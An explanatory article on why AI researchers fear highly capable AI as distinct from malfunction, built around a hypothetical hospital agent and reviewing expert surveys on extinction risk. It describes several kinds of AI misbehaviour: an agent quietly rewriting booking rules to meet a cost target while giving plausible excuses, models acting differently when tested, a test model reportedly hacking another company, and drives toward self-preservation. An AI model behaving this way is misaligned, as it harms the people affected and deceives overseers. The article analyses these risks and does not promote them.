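# Why AI researchers worry that AI may become too capable, and how this differs from worry about malfunctioning or rogue AI

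## What it means for an AI to be too capable, to malfunction or to go rogue

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how people can prevent it. Researchers have at least two different worries. One is that AI systems will fail, as a bridge or a drug can, and public discussion often treats this as the only danger. The other is that a system with enough ability could do great damage, or leave people unable to run their own affairs, even if every part of it works.

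Researchers worry most about AI becoming too capable when they discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They disagree about how near it is. In a September 2026 CBS News article, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says it is getting close, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says today's systems are nowhere near humans in general ability. Much of the argument about capability does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, though, and an example set in a hospital is enough to explain the terms.

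### One hospital, four kinds of harm

Suppose a hospital's managers tell an AI agent to cut running costs by a tenth. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks largely on its own, using tools such as email and databases. This one can order supplies, draw up staff rotas and book beds. To distinguish the ways this could go wrong, it helps to ask what part the agent's capability played and whether anything broke.

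The agent might mistake the price of one syringe for the price of a box of a hundred and order a hundredth of what the wards need, so that the wards run out. This is a pure malfunction, because the system has stopped working as intended but is not pursuing a wrong goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives a similar example in which an agent running a power grid does not register that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a power cut.

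Now suppose the sums are right. The agent works out that elderly patients with several illnesses cost the most, and that small delays in their appointments send many of them to other hospitals. It adjusts the booking rules a little each week, gives a plausible reason each time, and reaches its target two months early. The managers wanted the same care for less money, but in their instruction they mentioned only the money. This is misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes something similar in an experiment where human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

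Or suppose a criminal gets a manager's password. He tells the agent to pay suppliers' invoices into his own account and to identify the patients who would pay the most to keep their records private. The agent does both well. This is misuse, because the wrong intention is the criminal's.

In the last case, the agent saves money and the patients do well, without any error, crime or unwanted goal, so the managers give it more to do. Planners retire and nobody replaces them. After some years, the agent's plans depend on thousands of small adjustments that no one at the hospital could check, and when it proposes closing a ward, the board cannot judge whether that is wise. The hospital also could not get through a week without it. The harm is that people can no longer judge the agent's decisions or replace them with their own, and they lost that ability because the agent was good at its job. Bengio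 and colleagues call the large-scale version "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI so heavily that human control wears away.

There is some evidence for the first step of that process. In one clinical study they cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. This decline did not require the tool to make any mistakes. One study over a few months cannot settle whether the loss lasts, or whether it matters while the tool is still available. People also check AI output less than they should. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI.

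### Why misalignment looks like a breakdown

Of the four cases, the rewritten booking rules cause the most confusion, because sensible people can disagree about whether the agent is faulty. The managers wanted a tool that would save money without hurting patients, so they consider an agent that hurts patients defective. The engineers who examine it may find no bug, because they are comparing it with its instructions and training rather than with what the managers wanted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that misaligned systems "work exactly as programmed" while pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted. Official vocabulary does not resolve this disagreement, since Bengio and colleagues classify both unreliable answers and loss of control as "malfunctions".

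We can distinguish these cases by imagining each agent with a different level of skill. If the agent that misread the price list had been better at arithmetic, the syringes would have arrived. The agent that rewrote the booking rules endangered patients only because it was competent. With the same goal but less skill, it would have done less harm, because its plan would have been crude and poorly justified, and a ward sister would have rejected it in five minutes.

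Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against an AI's mistakes as it does against human ones, and the first remedy they list is to make the AI more capable. That remedy would make the hospital's misaligned agent a worse problem. Testing is also less dependable for such an agent. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a system can behave well in the trial and differently on the wards.

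"Rogue AI" is the popular name for this kind of danger, or at least for the cases in which an AI acts against its operators and outside their control. CBS News used the phrase in September 2026, writing that a model under test at the AI company OpenAI "went rogue" and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The word is an unfortunate one. A rogue elephant has turned vicious, and a rogue trader has betrayed his employer, so the phrase suggests either that the machine has snapped or that it bears somebody a grudge. The hospital's agent did neither. It had a target and it met the target. The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same complaint under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and located the danger in the scarce resources that people need to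 live, which an AI might put to some other use. (Why very different goals might all lead a machine to gather resources is a separate argument, known as instrumental convergence.)

### Capability and propensity

Researchers distinguish a system's capability from its propensity. Capability is what the system is able to do, regardless of what it tends to do or is asked to do. Propensity is how readily it uses a capability in a given way, for example against its developer's wishes. The hospital could test its agent's capability by checking whether it can write a false discharge note that would fool a doctor, and its propensity by checking whether it writes one when the deadline is close and the savings are short. An agent that could write such a note perfectly might never do so.

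Some kinds of disaster therefore require more than capability. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the scenarios that most people picture, where AI systems themselves undermine human control and nobody can easily regain it. The systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must have a tendency to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed them where they have the access and opportunity to do damage. People who fear capability in this sense usually also claim that the other two conditions will be hard to rule out once the first one holds.

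The two properties can also move in opposite directions. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the model to be its best-aligned release to that date, and also significantly more capable than any earlier one, with users giving it more autonomy. According to the model's system card, a document describing a model and its tests, this best-aligned model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any that Anthropic had released. The online notes *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduce the statement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's explanation, an analogy with mountain guides. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the novice never gets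 them near the difficult faces.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and the hospital gives it 1,000 tasks a day, which makes one harmful act every ten days. Its successor does something harmful only once in 20,000 tasks, but it is so useful that the hospital gives it 10,000 tasks a day. Now there is a harmful act every two days, and each may be worse, because the successor has access to more of the hospital. Anthropic's verdict that its latest model is its riskiest is a judgement about its own product, not a measurement of this sort, though a company has little to gain from saying so.

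Greater capability can worsen all four of the hospital's problems in this way, including simple errors, even though it makes them rarer. Bengio and colleagues find that hallucinations, the confident false statements chatbots sometimes make, have generally become less likely, though mistakes remain common on more complex tasks. But people give a more reliable agent larger jobs and check its work less, so the remaining errors can spread further before anyone catches them.

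The difficulty with a misaligned agent is supervising it. Shah and colleagues expect this to get harder as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer widens. Bengio and colleagues also point to some early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

A more capable AI can give a criminal more help. Perfect obedience would not prevent that and might make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that even an aligned artificial general intelligence, a future AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise that risk, but argue that alignment need not do so in principle.

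The hospital can no longer judge its own agent solely because the agent is so capable. If the agent had been mediocre, the hospital would still have needed its planners, and they would have kept their skills. Losing the ability to judge the agent also weakens the hospital's defence against everything else, because staff who cannot follow the agent's decisions will not notice when it misreads a price list or takes orders from a thief.

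### Turing, Good, Wiener and Hawking

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer, and from the start it concerned machines that work. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can digital computers think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at crucial moments, humanity would still "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another radio talk from about the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he was less hopeful about people keeping control, and said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, another British mathematician, described how machines might become that capable. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*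 (1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion". Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on the machines, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, named this process the "intelligence explosion", an idea that present-day researchers have reworked around automated AI research. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote Good tend to drop this proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence, which states that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

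Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that a machine could be dangerous without surpassing human intelligence, if it acted so fast that people understood what it was doing too late to stop it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to existing programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He imagined a bottle factory running for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupt, with a mountain of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nor did Wiener think people could rely on a machine's obedience, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has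 started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire", which the hospital's managers had failed to do.

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI was worried about malfunction, and had written that the real danger was unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, as with any complex code that people do not fully understand. Hawking replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, he explained, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs, much as an anthill is in trouble when someone with no ill will towards ants floods the valley for a hydroelectric scheme. Because this danger depends on the AI's goals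 differing from ours, his answer describes misalignment and not ability by itself. Later in the session, in reply to a question about unemployment, he described a danger that does not require a misaligned machine. Machines might produce everything people need, and most people could still end up miserably poor if the owners kept the wealth.

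## The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers

To learn what AI researchers in general expect, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. The October 2023 survey drew 2,778 researchers, making it the largest survey of the field up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results as a preprint in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues under the same title in October 2025. Headlines mostly reported a single number from it, a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. That number comes from several differently worded questions, including one specifically about losing control of AI.

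### How the survey worked

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading venues. Five are conferences, where researchers publish most work in this field: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI. The sixth is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found email addresses for 20,066 people, but about 1,600 of the addresses did not work. Of the people the team could reach, 15% answered at least one question.

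The survey team first offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. Many more of the paid group replied, so the team then offered everyone $50 or a donation to charity. The survey took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because mentioning it might have made people who already worried about AI more likely to take part.

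To keep the survey short, the team showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents. On some topics it wrote several versions of the same question and gave each person one at random. The groups answering different versions should otherwise be alike, so the researchers can compare their answers to see how much the wording matters. Only 655 people answered one of the questions about extinction, because most of the other 2,000 received a different version. Some people have mistaken this for a high refusal rate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

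### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Every respondent received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, not that 5% of researchers expect a disaster. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger numbers. One respondent in ten put at least 25% on the worst outcome.

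Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though almost half of this group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. A majority (55%) said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Slightly more respondents said they would be optimistic for humanity if progress over the next five years were faster (38%) than if it were slower (35%).

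Each respondent was also assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
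| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 10% in the second row is odd because it is higher than the 5% for the broader question. Any future in which people's inability to control AI causes extinction is also one in which AI advances cause it, so the second probability cannot be larger than the first. No respondent saw both questions, though, so none contradicted themselves.

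Much of the difference between the medians comes from people giving round numbers. When asked for a probability, they tend to write 5% or 10%, and few write 7%. If 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median drops to 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. A difference of four percentage points was therefore enough to double the median.

The smaller gap, between the first two means, is probably not due to chance. Based on the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report, random allocation alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. The 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents, found a gap in the same direction, 15.7% against 20.5%. The wording is a more likely explanation. Naming a cause makes an outcome easier to picture, and people tend to judge what they can picture as more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983, when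 one group gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if people could not control AI.

For these reasons, the 10% is at most evidence that when researchers imagine AI causing a catastrophe on this scale, loss of control is a large part of what they imagine. It does not show that they consider loss of control more likely than AI-caused extinction in general, which would make no sense. The question also doesn't specify why control fails, so a respondent could have been thinking of a misaligned system that outwits its operators, or of the kind of dependence that left the hospital's board unable to judge its agent's plans.

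### Which harms worry researchers most

Another part of the survey is more specific. The team described eleven scenarios to 1,345 respondents and asked how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. Sorted by the kinds of harm in the hospital example, with the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the scenarios are:

| Kind of harm | Scenario | Share concerned |
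|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Misuse | AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| Misuse | Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Misuse | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Harm without a fault | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Harm without a fault | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
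| Harm without a fault | Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | over 30% |
| Harm without a fault | People spend time with AI instead of each other | over 30% |
| Misalignment | A powerful AI's goals are "not set right" and it causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| Misalignment | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions | over 30% |
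| Malfunction or misalignment | Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | over 30% |

Some of these scenarios are hard to classify. The one about public opinion leaves out who is behind the manipulation, so it could describe a propagandist using an effective tool or an AI pursuing its own aims. Bias is even harder to classify, because a hiring system that learns to prefer men may be reproducing its employer's past decisions very accurately. Applicants would consider such a system faulty even though it matches its data.

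The five highest-rated scenarios all involve AI that works. Deepfakes do more damage when they are convincing, and surveillance software is more useful to a dictator when it identifies people correctly. This fits the idea that researchers worry about capability and what people will do with it. Grace and colleagues ranked all eleven scenarios by degree of concern, and the two wrong-goal scenarios, which are closest to the popular picture of rogue AI, came seventh and tenth.

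But we can't tell from the list whether researchers fear capability more than malfunction, because it includes almost no malfunctions. None of the scenarios involves an AI misreading a scan or overloading a power grid through plain error. The closest is bias, which is an awkward example. Respondents could add a scenario, but only 115 did. If the list had included plain error, it might have ranked anywhere.

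The ratings also combine judgements of how bad a scenario would be and how likely it is. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so a researcher could reasonably rate them as more concerning than an AI catastrophe while believing that the catastrophe would be far worse.

One question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) summarises an argument about how a capable system could cause harm, made by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's main concern about highly advanced AI is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where the quality of a decision depends on the goal people have given the system. If the system controls many quantities but its goal covers only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes, and people may care about those a great deal. The hospital's managers, for example, specified costs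 but not waiting times. Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with its task.

Of the 1,322 people who answered, 54% considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and another 32% considered it moderately important. 5% thought it was not a real problem. Most respondents also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. 31% said it is more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% said it is less valuable. So a large majority of the researchers who answered take seriously the argument that a system could cause damage because it is competent. This question did not measure how likely they thought the damage was, though, and an important problem can still have a good chance of being solved.

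Respondents made separate predictions about AI systems' capabilities and propensities, and were fairly confident about future capabilities but much less confident that the systems would seek power. For the most advanced systems of 2043, 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% thought it likely or very likely that some would frequently surprise people. Of the eleven traits in the survey, only "take actions to attain power", the one that matters most to stories of machines taking over, had a median answer below an even chance.

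Respondents were divided on whether AI capabilities might suddenly start improving faster. A group of 299 assessed the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely, while 29% called it likely or quite likely.

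### The other rounds

The 2016 and 2022 rounds drew participants from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part in 2022. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both rounds. But in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace points out that the share of researchers who put that probability at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9% between the two rounds. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely *good* outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68%.

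After ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents' aggregate forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 round included four new venues, but that is unlikely to explain the fall, since authors from the two original conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's. Researchers seem to have concluded that very capable AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous.

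AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but has not published the results. Its FAQ listed them as "coming soon" at about the time the journal version appeared in October 2025, and still did in June 2026. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They note that prediction markets by then put the arrival of human-level AI in the 2030s. The survey's forecast dates for human-level AI are therefore probably out of date as a guide to expert opinion. Nobody can tell whether its extinction numbers are also out of date until the 2024 results appear.

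### Criticisms and replies

About 85% of the people invited did not respond. If worried researchers were more willing to spend 16 minutes on the survey, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey this size, which is true but does not show that the respondents were typical. Its better answer comes from asking respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% described the subject as a particular interest. The median answer to the extinction questions was still 5% among those who had thought about it a little or very little, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm about it.

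The team also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of nonrespondents. Women and people working in industry were clearly less likely to respond, as were people in Asia, by a smaller margin. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction probability of 10%, twice the median for those who took it in Europe or North America, so more responses from Asia might have raised the overall result.

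People's opinions can also keep them from responding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined to answer. Grace knows of a few such cases and doubts that there are many. When AI Impacts invited people who skipped the 2024 round to explain why, only 12 did, and two of them gave reasons of this kind, among others. Twelve replies are far too few to show whether such cases are common.

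Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that busy senior people ignore such emails and leave the survey to their juniors. She is right that senior people respond less, since authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Of respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents, although the share was lower (48%) among people with 20 years or more in their field. Mitchell also complains that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The checks above don't address this, because they compare people within the six venues. Researchers who study discrimination or surveillance might well have ranked the eleven scenarios differently.

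Some critics distrust the survey because part of its funding came from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into the risk of extinction from AI. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any funder. She adds that much of the survey's money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

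Dietterich's objection to the questions is more serious. He thinks many of them take the viewpoint of people who already expect doom, and he dislikes having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question that everyone received includes that assumption, but the three extinction questions mention only "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and the answers to them were no lower than the answers to the first. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

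Still, the survey gives good evidence that wording can change answers a lot. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two ought to be nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. The extinction answers look steady by comparison, but the extinction questions were also much more alike, and all of them asked for a percentage.

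In a separate 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that the way a question is asked can greatly change the answers. College graduates who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Because the second group got both the examples and a new format, we cannot tell which made the difference.

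Grace gives several reasons to think her respondents did mean something like 5%. A person who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents wrote 10% or much more, and these answers are unlikely all to be attempts to express a tiny fraction. And if seeing examples of rare events lowers people's estimates, those who have thought longest about AI risk should give the lowest numbers, but in her survey they gave slightly higher ones. These arguments are sensible, though that last group may have thought about the subject because it already worried them. Asking some AI researchers for odds instead of percentages would test the question directly, but none of the survey's published extinction questions does that. For now, the safest conclusion is that many researchers consider the risk too large to dismiss, while the exact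 figure deserves much less confidence.

Dietterich also doubts that people answering a survey carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather see money go to studies of particular risks. Grace does not claim that her respondents did such an analysis. She calls their forecasts rough estimates, but argues that they are useful because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. A survey is a reasonable way to test that assumption, which turns out to be false. But a survey measures opinion, so if most AI researchers have never analysed the risk, asking 2,778 of them instead of 738 only measures their guesses more precisely.

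Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey invites speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism", and that such vague ideas distract from harms AI is already doing. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk real and that at least one survey should ask, but her reply does not specify a mechanism.

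AI Impacts acknowledges a closely related weakness in the survey. The questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts does not know how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace notes that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. A researcher who pictures a machine killing everyone in pursuit of a badly chosen goal could give the same 10% as one who pictures people surviving in comfort but no longer deciding anything, because machines that work perfectly make better decisions.

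## What other surveys and public statements say researchers fear

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI does catastrophic or irreversible harm. Yet the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts gave extinction, or something like it, a 5% chance. Both results can be right, because AI Impacts asks researchers how likely they think certain disasters are, while the UCL team asked them to name their greatest worry in their own words.

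### Worries in researchers' own words

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers posted online since 2020, and offered no payment. People started 7,595 surveys and finished 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260. The team's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number analysed. Both rates are well below the 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

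The question about worries drew 3,718 written answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), "misuse" (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). By "misuse" the team means incorrect or inappropriate use. More people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk.

The AI Impacts list had almost no plain malfunctions on it, but an open question lets people name any worry. Here, 4.0% named poor performance, such as AI stating falsehoods with confidence, and the same share named alignment and control. Alignment and existential risk together come to at most 7.4%, if no answer fell into both categories, which is about the same share as jobs. So when researchers can name only one worry, few choose breakdowns or rogue AI, and far more choose what people will do with the technology.

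That does not always mean they fear how capable it is. One respondent wrote that the problem was not a superintelligent AI going rogue but people using "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a particular case, so it is often unclear who they thought would do the harm, or whether it would be deliberate.

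Respondents' answers varied with their expectations about capability. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment, though that was more than the 1% among those who disagreed. The group was much less likely than those who disagreed to name hype (2% against 10%).

The fourth AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers distinguish between what worries them most and the worst outcome they believe is possible. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Of the respondents, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI whose goals are badly set. Yet their median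 estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%.

The median therefore appears to have doubled from 5% in 2023, but this is again mostly because people answer in round numbers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the share who answered 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, although the 51% covers all three versions of the question. The response rate also fell to 10%, with 1,580 people in the final analysis. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

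### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Severin Field, then a fellow at the Cambridge ERA:AI programme, emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, but Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from the fellowship. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

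They rated nine statements, which Field had drawn from interviews with AI researchers. In the results table, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the risk deserves serious work but public discussion exaggerates it.

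The respondents were divided on control. 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced AIs to spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Field found two sets of answers that tended to go together. People who thought of future AI as a tool were more likely to believe that they could turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". The other outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the expectation of self-preservation drives with the belief that researchers should be concerned. The outlooks describe patterns in the answers and don't divide respondents into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where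 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This threshold is low, so many respondents must have held some views from each outlook.

Neither outlook clearly covers the hospital whose agent did everything well. Its managers could truthfully say that the agent was a tool they were free to turn off, but they could not have got through a week without it. One of Field's respondents raised a similar concern. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, this person wrote that people think it comes from "rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

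Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the arguments. Survey respondents said how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so more than a third knew at least a little about it.

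People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think they could always turn AI off, but the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. They were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Familiarity with instrumental convergence had almost no relationship (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned.

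The sample may partly explain this weak correlation. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through the fellowship. They know the vocabulary from their work, and they strongly disagreed that people can always turn AI off, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 2.93 for academics. Ten such people in a group of 111 can create a weak correlation even if familiarity makes no difference to anyone else. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

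An experiment within the survey offers a little evidence on this point. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. When participants rated the statements again afterwards, their views had moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, one might have expected a bigger change. But a five-minute excerpt is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text.

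People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. The share who expected self-preservation drives was more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the low concern, but Field's data do not show the strong link the paper describes.

### Separating capability from failure

Neither UCL nor Field asked directly whether capability is more dangerous than unreliability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It reports a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The 272 participants rated the severity of 24 risks over the following five years, each rating only the risks they knew about.

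Three of the 24 risks closely match the distinctions in the hospital example. The first is "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception, weapons design and cyber-offence that increase a system's potential for mass harm. The second is AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines the third, "lack of capability or robustness", as AI that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions.

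The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations add no new safeguards. This was the highest estimate among the five risks they rated most severe, which did not include unreliability. The estimate for misaligned goals was about 17%. With practical, affordable safeguards, the estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for misaligned goals.

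The definitions weaken this as evidence that experts fear capability more than malfunction. The description that participants read includes mass harm from criminals, from misaligned AI and from "failure in the AI system". The category was likely to score highly because it covers so many routes to disaster and includes only abilities that could cause one. The result still shows that these experts consider some abilities dangerous in themselves, however the harm comes about.

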